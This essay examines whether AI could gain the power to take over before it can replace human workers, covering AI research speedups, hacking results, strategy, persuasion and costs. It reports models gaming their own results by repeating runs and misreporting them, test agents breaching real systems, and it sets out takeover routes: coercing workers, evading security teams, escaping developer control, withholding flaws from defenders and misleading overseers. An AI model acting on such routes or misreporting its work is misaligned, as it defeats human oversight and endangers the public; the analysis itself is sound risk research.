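AI that could take over might not be able to replace most workers, since it could make people do the physical work. Lee, who is much more sceptical than Cotra about robots, accepts that this is possible in principle. He thinks AI could make all of a society's important decisions a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them exactly what to do.

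Lee thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people and hopes that they would refuse to work for the AI. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. However many workers it needed, the AI would also need some way to punish or reward them. People have often worked for rulers they hated when refusing was dangerous, but the AI's control might be fragile if it relied on human guards, who could also refuse.

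A takeover could show a lot or a little about AI's ability to do other work, depending on how the AI took over. If it used scientific research and long-term planning, it could probably already do most desk jobs or learn them quickly. If it seized control of existing weapons, it might have few other abilities. In either case, to stay in control it would have to keep food and electricity supplied and equipment repaired, so it would need to be a competent administrator or have people do that work. It could do all this without being cheap or good at manual work.

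Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that misaligned AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or forcing people to build the infrastructure it needed. In that case, most people might still have their jobs when the AI took control, and lose them only after building the machines that replaced them.

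## Is AI research being automated ahead of other work?

AI research could be among the first skilled occupations that AI learns to do from start to finish. Almost all of it happens on computers, and much of it produces a number that shows whether an idea worked, such as a model's training time or test score. An AI agent can try thousands of variations and keep those that improve the number. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks of this kind, including training small language models.

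An AI company can also use a new model for its own research without needing a customer or licence, and it has a strong motive to do so. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to automate its research could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.

The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, so employment statistics would hardly change if AI did all of their work. But a company's systems might then improve very quickly, including at the skills needed to seize power, and one company could have an AI capable of a takeover while nearly everyone outside it still had a job. This would require AI to automate research well before most other work, and the automation to speed up progress a great deal.

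### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about the speedup comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result.

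The main public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

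The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

Faster progress is not necessarily due to AI. METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from faster growth in its training computation, but thinks that other factors unrelated to AI played a large part in late 2025. One employee thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had also sped up earlier on three of four measures, apparently because human researchers had developed reasoning models, which work through a problem before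 answering. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, though Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

Outsiders can't check this guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible because they would show competitors what had sped up its research. METR takes no payment from AI companies and kept control of its conclusions, but it depends on those companies for access. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), and investors like rapid progress.

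Even so, Anthropic does not seem to have exaggerated. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that by METR's calculation one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

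### How much faster the researchers work

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her estimate has three steps:

1. AI improves because developers use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. Faster research affects only the algorithms, so to double overall progress the algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast.
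2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speedup, or about four to nine times.
3. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace for several months, they would by now need a speedup of perhaps ten times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and each step depends on an assumption that nobody has tested well. The result is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls on the company's messaging system, where they estimated their own speedup at about 12 times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people who build AI may overrate how much it helps them.

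METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that measured people's progress instead of relying on their impressions. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Because both groups used AI, the experiment can't show how much faster either was than people working without it. It does show that a newer model can make a researcher much more productive than an older one does, at least on a task with a clear score.

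A tenfold speedup is very different from replacing nine in ten researchers. Cotra compares the speedup to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. People still choose the questions and judge the answers, and the company may want more researchers because each one achieves much more.

### Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while people only supervise. The report also describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories,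 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By this measure, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. One weakness is that Anthropic's own model did the grading. This affects the growth since February less, because a grader that consistently overrated AI's role would have inflated both figures. But if Claude came to lead the easier tasks first, the remaining tasks would be harder, and the share it leads might not keep rising as fast.

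The 26% also can't account for much of the speedup by itself. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, which is only 1.35 times as fast. If Cotra's figure of ten is even roughly right, most of the gain must come from tasks that people still lead but finish much faster with AI's help.

### What AI can do without a researcher

In two studies published in 2026, AI agents tried to do research alone and failed. Kirgis and colleagues obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers, having spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

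The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed directions much like the ones the authors took, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance, but they responded by adding caveats without changing direction.

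Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have favoured their own approach to the question. Any such bias probably did not change the verdict much, since both agents ignored explicit instructions on length and produced papers that no conference would have accepted for review.

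*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test by Epoch AI with a more measurable goal. Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. It compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

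Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, although their own notes indicated that this would be misleading. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch AI then tried newer models whose training data probably described the human method. These models did better but still did not match the human method, so coming up with ideas was not the only difficulty.

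Epoch AI set a demanding standard by comparing the models with a human idea that had succeeded. Most research ideas fail, and nobody gave human researchers the same budget to see how many would have matched the published method. The misleading write-ups are a bigger obstacle to automation. If people have to check every result an AI reports, the number of checkers limits how fast the research can go.

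The researchers whom Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) had expected something like this, with AI taking over engineering sooner than generating ideas. One Anthropic employee told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. An agent with poor judgement can be extremely useful to somebody with good judgement, so Anthropic's research could speed up greatly even though agents fail when working alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff saw early signs that this might change. The agents that failed were also older than the models Anthropic was using internally by October.

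AI can't fully replace ordinary office workers either. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results to the same standard as a colleague's work. The best models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that newer models still did not meet the standard for employees. AI therefore seems to speed up AI research more than other work, but there is little sign that it is closer to automating research fully. This partly supports Erdil and Barnett, who argued that research requires many of the same skills as other work. For example, agents that give up too early and misreport what they did would also cause problems in an accounts department.

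### Whether software alone could cause an explosion

If AI took over all of AI research, each generation of AI could build a better one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether this loop could become a software-only intelligence explosion. If it could, a company would not have to wait for new chip factories, and AI progress might far outrun progress in the wider economy. If the company needed ever more chips, it would depend on mines, factories and power plants that still employed many people.

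The loop could slow down because good ideas become harder to find. Suppose that doubling the quality of the software also doubles the amount of useful research AI can do. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if it requires less than twice as much research, and more time if it requires more than twice as much. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* reduces the dispute to a single quantity, roughly how much more research each doubling requires than the last, which nobody can yet measure. Erdil and Besiroglu disagree about it with the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*.

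Experiments could also hold the loop back. Testing ideas takes computing power, and a million AI researchers sharing enough chips for a thousand might spend most of their time waiting. How much this matters depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which the mix of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one input can replace the other.

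A standard formula shows why the value 1 is so important. Let C be computing power for experiments and L the amount of research labour, both measured relative to today, and suppose that they matter equally now. The total research effort is then

(½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ).

If computing power stays fixed while AI multiplies the labour, the formula gives these results:

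| Research labour | Research effort at an elasticity of 0.7 | Research effort at an elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | Unlimited |

At 0.7, even an infinite number of researchers could not raise the total effort more than fivefold. An explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. But near the limit, extra AI researchers would add almost nothing while ideas kept getting harder to find, so progress would speed up at first and then slow down.

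The elasticity of 0.7 comes from a 2014 estimate of how easily machines and workers can replace each other in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that an elasticity this low would make a software-only explosion fizzle out. Epoch AI used 0.7 only as an example and said it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

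*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate how easily labour and computing power can replace each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Its basic model implied that they replace each other easily. Its alternative model, which took into account that experiments at the frontier have to grow along with the largest AI systems, implied that they hardly do. The two results support opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, so the conclusion depends more on the choice of model than on the data.

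There is some reason to doubt that the elasticity has been as low as 0.7 throughout the field's history. Since 2012, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred-million-fold, and research labour perhaps a few thousand-fold. If the elasticity had always been 0.7 and the two inputs matter equally today, computing power would have been so scarce in 2012 that extra researchers would have added almost nothing. Yet a handful of talented people made a great difference at the time. On the other hand, researchers in 2012 could learn a lot from small experiments, which may no longer be enough to make the discoveries that matter most for the largest models.

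METR's assessment doesn't settle whether AI research is being automated ahead of other work. Algorithms at Anthropic may be improving two or three times as fast as before, which is still below a limit of five. A threefold speedup would take about 26 times as much labour at an elasticity of 0.7 and nine times as much at an elasticity of 1, so good measurements of researchers' output could help to show which elasticity is more accurate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the evidence Anthropic redacted included the analysis of bottlenecks.

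Even a loop that stopped early could change which capability comes first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. If research effort rose fivefold and software improved five times as fast, a company with a fixed stock of chips would make about two and a half years of progress at the old rate every year. If its stock of chips kept growing at its previous rate, it would make three. Most employers would then have much less time to adopt each generation of AI before a better one arrived, even though this is far slower than decades of progress in a few months.

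### The forecasts of November 2026

Davidson had modelled these feedbacks in 2023. In his model, the share of tasks AI can do depends on the computing power used to train it, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. As AI can do more tasks, it takes over part of the research on algorithms and chips, which brings the remaining tasks within reach sooner. His estimate of about three years between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them therefore already included a good deal of automated research. He based this projection on assumptions about the whole economy, when AI did little of the work of building AI and nobody could check the feedback against a company's records.

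Many forecasters had expected AI to speed up progress less than METR's assessment suggests. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI Futures Project calculated from METR's figures that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Its own most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. The speedup also came about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

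In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore shortened their group's forecasts. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that an AI company would rather keep it and have no human researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without it. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

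These two forecasts leave very little time between automated research and automated office work. Suppose somebody gives the superhuman researcher an 80% chance of arriving during 2027, with every month equally likely, and gives AI that can do all white-collar work a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year. In five out of eight cases where the researcher arrives in 2027, the white-collar AI must then arrive by the end of the year too. If the gap between the two were always the same, it would be four and a half months. With chances of 60% and 35%, it would be five months. Greenblatt's typical gap of 1.75 years between similar milestones was several times longer.

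The group estimated its dates in several ways, and most gave 2027. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for automated tasks gave late 2027. Extending the speedups reported by staff gave mid-2028. The runs of the group's full model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. Nearly all of these methods rely on numbers from one company, so they are much less independent than they look. The model behind the February date had also given the current speedup a very low probability, and Lifland and colleagues say they could not work out why it had been wrong.

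The failures in the tests of unaided agents are a further reason for doubt. A company can't dismiss the people who check an AI's results until the AI stops misjudging them, and it is unclear how fast AI is improving at this. But if the forecasts are roughly right, most firms would not have time to approve a budget, let alone reorganise, between the automation of research and the arrival of AI that can do all office work. In that time, the company that owned the AI could have it work on any skill the company chose, including those most useful for a takeover.

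## How strong is AI at hacking, strategy and persuasion?

Bostrom's list of skills that would help an AI seize power includes hacking, strategy and social manipulation. Hacking is the easiest of these to measure, since an intruder either gets in or doesn't, and AI has improved at it very quickly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that in 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner exercises. By November 2026 a model could break into a carefully defended practice network without human help.

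### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but did not put it on general sale. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale attacks more likely that year. Anthropic therefore began Project Glasswing to help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers did. The project gave the model to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations that look after critical software.

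Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to use flaws than its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model could turn flaws into a complete attack.

Companies benefit from describing their products as powerful, and sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of tests, and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that some of these comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Many of the tests were also so easy that both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum.

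Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measure exploitation, the ability to use a known flaw. On this measure, the version Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found the same flaws if anybody had spent as much on looking. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a program that people and AI tools had already checked thoroughly. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was that it raised fewer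 false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

An attacker has to find a flaw and exploit it, whereas a defender can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. If AI gets much better only at exploiting flaws, attackers therefore benefit more. Defenders also benefit, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

### Tests on simulated networks

Tests on single flaws are weak evidence of how well a model could run a long hacking campaign. AISI therefore builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan an attack, carry it through many steps and recover when one fails. The May results below come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

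| Simulated network | What the model faced | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network with a planted route of 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert | April: Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. May: a later version completed it in 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system that takes seven steps to attack | April: Mythos Preview failed. May: the later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
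| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted route | December: AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time |

Small errors add up over a long attack. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and the model could not retry, April's success rate of three in ten attempts would mean getting each step right about 96% of the time. May's rate of six in ten would mean about 98%. An attack of 100 steps would then have succeeded about 2% of the time in April and 20% in May. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a modest gain in reliability can still make much longer operations feasible.

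AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models could do with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the hardest of the three networks. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their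 own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive had expected the network to remain unsolved for much longer. Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove perfect reliability, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would get the same result about once in 20 tries.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, which no earlier model had reached. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI's results support the rating. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found clear limits in tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of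 the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra is less impressive at office work. In the same month that AISI tested it, Epoch AI found that it still did not meet the standard for Epoch's own employees. This supports part of Kokotajlo's case, because AI has become good at a skill that would help it seize power before becoming good at ordinary office work.

The comparison favours hacking over office work, though. A hacker can try a thousand things and needs only one to work, and in a simulation nobody notices the failures, whereas a colleague who asks for a report wants it to be right the first time. Security engineers also have to decide what to protect, persuade managers to pay for it and avoid breaking systems that people are using. So even in security, AI could learn to carry out attacks long before it can replace the staff.

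### From breaking in to taking control

AISI's hardest network had automatic protections but no security team. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result therefore doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. The network was also smaller than most companies', and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that one standard protection was off and that the software lacked recent security updates.

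Some of the other limits matter less for a takeover. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, but a misaligned AI might ignore those safeguards anyway. An AI running inside the company that built it would also start with some access to the company's systems. And AISI regards the result as a lower bound, since a larger budget or better tools might improve it.

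The missing security team matters most, because an AI trying to control a country might have to enter many organisations without any of them noticing. If it had a 95% chance of entering each one unnoticed, and these chances were independent, it would have about an 8% chance of entering 50 unnoticed. One discovery could also lead the others to look for the same intruder. An AI that needed to enter only a few organisations, such as the AI companies themselves, would have much better odds.

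During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems that were not part of the tests. Most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In one case, agents taking a hacking test for OpenAI compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its security.

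To turn such access into power, an AI would have to make people obey it or do without them, and stop them from retaking control of their machines. States with excellent hackers have found this difficult. In December 2015, hackers whom the United States later linked to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers restored it by hand at the substations within about six hours. Russia kept attacking Ukrainian networks for years, but it still sent an army in 2022, and the army did not conquer the country either. An AI could attack far more targets at once than those hackers did. It would also gain more from hacking equipment that has no manual controls, such as some military drones, and automation will make such equipment more common.

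### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Defenders use the same models to repair flaws. The first 50 or so organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious ones, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join. By October, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), other security professionals who qualified could use the company's strongest models through a scheme with three levels of access. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). AISI staff also tried the models on a copy of their own research platform,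 and in two weeks they found and fixed several faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

If attackers and defenders have the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so defenders who look first can fix many of the flaws attackers would have used. But defenders have to repair flaws as well as find them, and old equipment may go without repairs for years. Dave Chismon of the NCSC also argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, who can let an AI agent try anything. A hospital can't let one experiment on the systems that keep its patients alive.

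In September 2026 officials saw record numbers of repairs but no comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI, although none exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). So far, then, AI has mostly made it faster and cheaper to exploit organisations that neglect routine precautions.

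Releasing a model to defenders first gives them a head start over criminals. On The Last Ones, models that anybody can download were about seven months behind the leading ones, according to The Decoder. That head start does not help much against the newest model, because a misaligned AI inside a laboratory could be ahead of every model that outside defenders had. If they later relied on it to check their software, it could report most of the flaws and withhold a few. Defenders would need a different model that they had better reason to trust to look for the rest.

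### Strategy

A plan to seize power might have to last for months or years, against opponents who change their behaviour as soon as they suspect something. AI can already bargain and scheme within fixed rules. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private and often break them. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. But in Diplomacy every player knows the rules, the map and what counts as winning.

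In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three general-purpose models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. The models tried to deceive their opponents and predict their moves, and in 95% of the games at least one side used nuclear weapons. Nuclear war would be bad for an AI that still depended on power stations and chip factories. The games also do not show how the models would do against experienced generals or diplomats.

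A strategist also needs to forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores people and models on the probabilities they give for future events. The score measures error, so 0 is perfect, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. In October 2025 the best human forecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, and the institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, give or take a year. But strategy requires predicting how opponents will react to one's own moves, whereas forecasters usually predict events that their forecasts cannot change.

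None of these tests pits an AI against capable people who are looking for it and can change their defences over several months. The closest evidence comes from long work projects, where AI has done badly. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, for example, gave up too early and did not change course when reviewers rejected their work. An AI that behaved this way while trying to seize power would probably soon fail. However, the agents ran on models from earlier in 2026, and AI companies are working hard to fix these faults because customers want agents that can manage long projects.

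Strategy could remain a weakness for longer than hacking because it is harder to practise. Cicero learned from records of about 40,000 games in which players had exchanged messages. A model would have far fewer seizures of power to learn from, mostly in accounts written afterwards, and no two began from the same position. It also cannot rehearse a coup the way it can rehearse breaking into a network. Developers could build simulations of governments and armies, but a model might then learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

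Human strategists face the same difficulty, though, and some succeed. Cortés had never overthrown an empire before he conquered the Aztecs. He relied partly on general abilities such as judging people, weighing risks and changing a plan that was failing. AI might acquire these abilities from ordinary work, such as running a business. In that case AI would get better at strategy as its general ability improved, even if nobody trained it to seize power. It would also become good at strategy at about the time it could replace senior managers, rather than years earlier.

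### Persuasion

An AI might use persuasion to recruit helpers, mislead the people who oversee it or win over the public. Controlled trials tell us most about the last of these. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, which was already two years old. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates with a clear winner.

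Chatbots shift political views less than that figure might suggest. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election and moved Donald Trump's supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the effect earlier studies had found for campaign advertisements, but nearly all of those supporters would still vote for Trump. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas most people can close the window when a chatbot starts to argue about politics.

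Developers can train models to be more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that such training increased their persuasive effect by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI that relied on false claims would be easier to expose, at least while people had other sources they trusted.

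An AI might not need majority support to take over. If it talked to 100 million people and persuaded one in 100,000 to help it, it would have a thousand helpers. Many of the others might report what it had asked them to do, so it would have to approach people selectively and test their loyalty first. Persuading an AI company's safety staff would be a different task, because they have expert knowledge and can examine the evidence. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI succeeds partly because it controls much of the evidence its overseers see.

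As with hacking, AI is better at persuasion itself than at the jobs that use it. It can already argue in writing about as well as an ordinary person, but a good salesperson also works out which customers are worth pursuing, keeps promises and maintains relationships for years. An AI would need those abilities too to keep a group of accomplices together.

### What the early skills leave out

An AI that could hack well and argue persuasively, but plan no better than the agents of 2026, could steal money, shut down services and talk some people into helping it. It would probably not end up in charge, mainly because it would lack the strategic skill to decide whom to approach and when, and how to respond to the first arrests or shutdowns.

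An AI that was weak at planning could rely on a human ally to plan for it, though the ally would then have a large say in who ruled afterwards. The AI might also escape to computers that its developers did not control and have copies of itself work on its weaknesses. Escaping and staying hidden is a much smaller task than defeating every government, and hacking is especially useful for it.

If AI gains the strategic skill it lacks only as its general ability improves, its early strength at hacking would bring a takeover forward by less than one would expect from the test results. By the time AI could plan a long campaign against capable opponents, it could probably also do most desk work. But it might still be years from being able to do most physical work, so it could still become able to seize power before it could replace human labour across the economy.

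## Must AI become cheaper than workers before it is dangerous?

AI can't replace labour across the economy until it costs no more than human workers in millions of jobs and there are enough chips to fill those jobs. A takeover might need only a few systems, so it might be possible before either condition is met. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive AIs, which then gradually become cheaper as chips and algorithms improve.

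### A million dollars a day

At a million dollars a day, the AI that Kokotajlo imagined behind a political faction would cost about $41,700 an hour. To compete with a worker who earns $40 an hour, it would have to become about 1,000 times cheaper, so its cost would have to halve ten times. For illustration, this would take five years if the cost halved every six months, or 20 months if it halved every two months.

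The measured rate lies between them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, or halves every three and a half to five months. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take three to four and a half years. For example, in April 2025 an OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months.

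Prices may fall more slowly for ordinary jobs than on tests, partly because some of the saving comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and these small models tend to do better on tests than their general ability warrants. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell by a factor of anywhere from 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

The calculation also assumes that the AI works at the speed of one person. If it did as much in an hour as a hundred people, the same work would cost $417 per person-hour. That cost would have to fall only tenfold, which would take a year or a year and a half.

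An AI system that costs a million dollars a day costs $365 million a year. Few employers could pay that, but it is less than 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A leading AI company or a large government could therefore afford several such systems years before anyone used them for ordinary work.

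### What AI agents cost now

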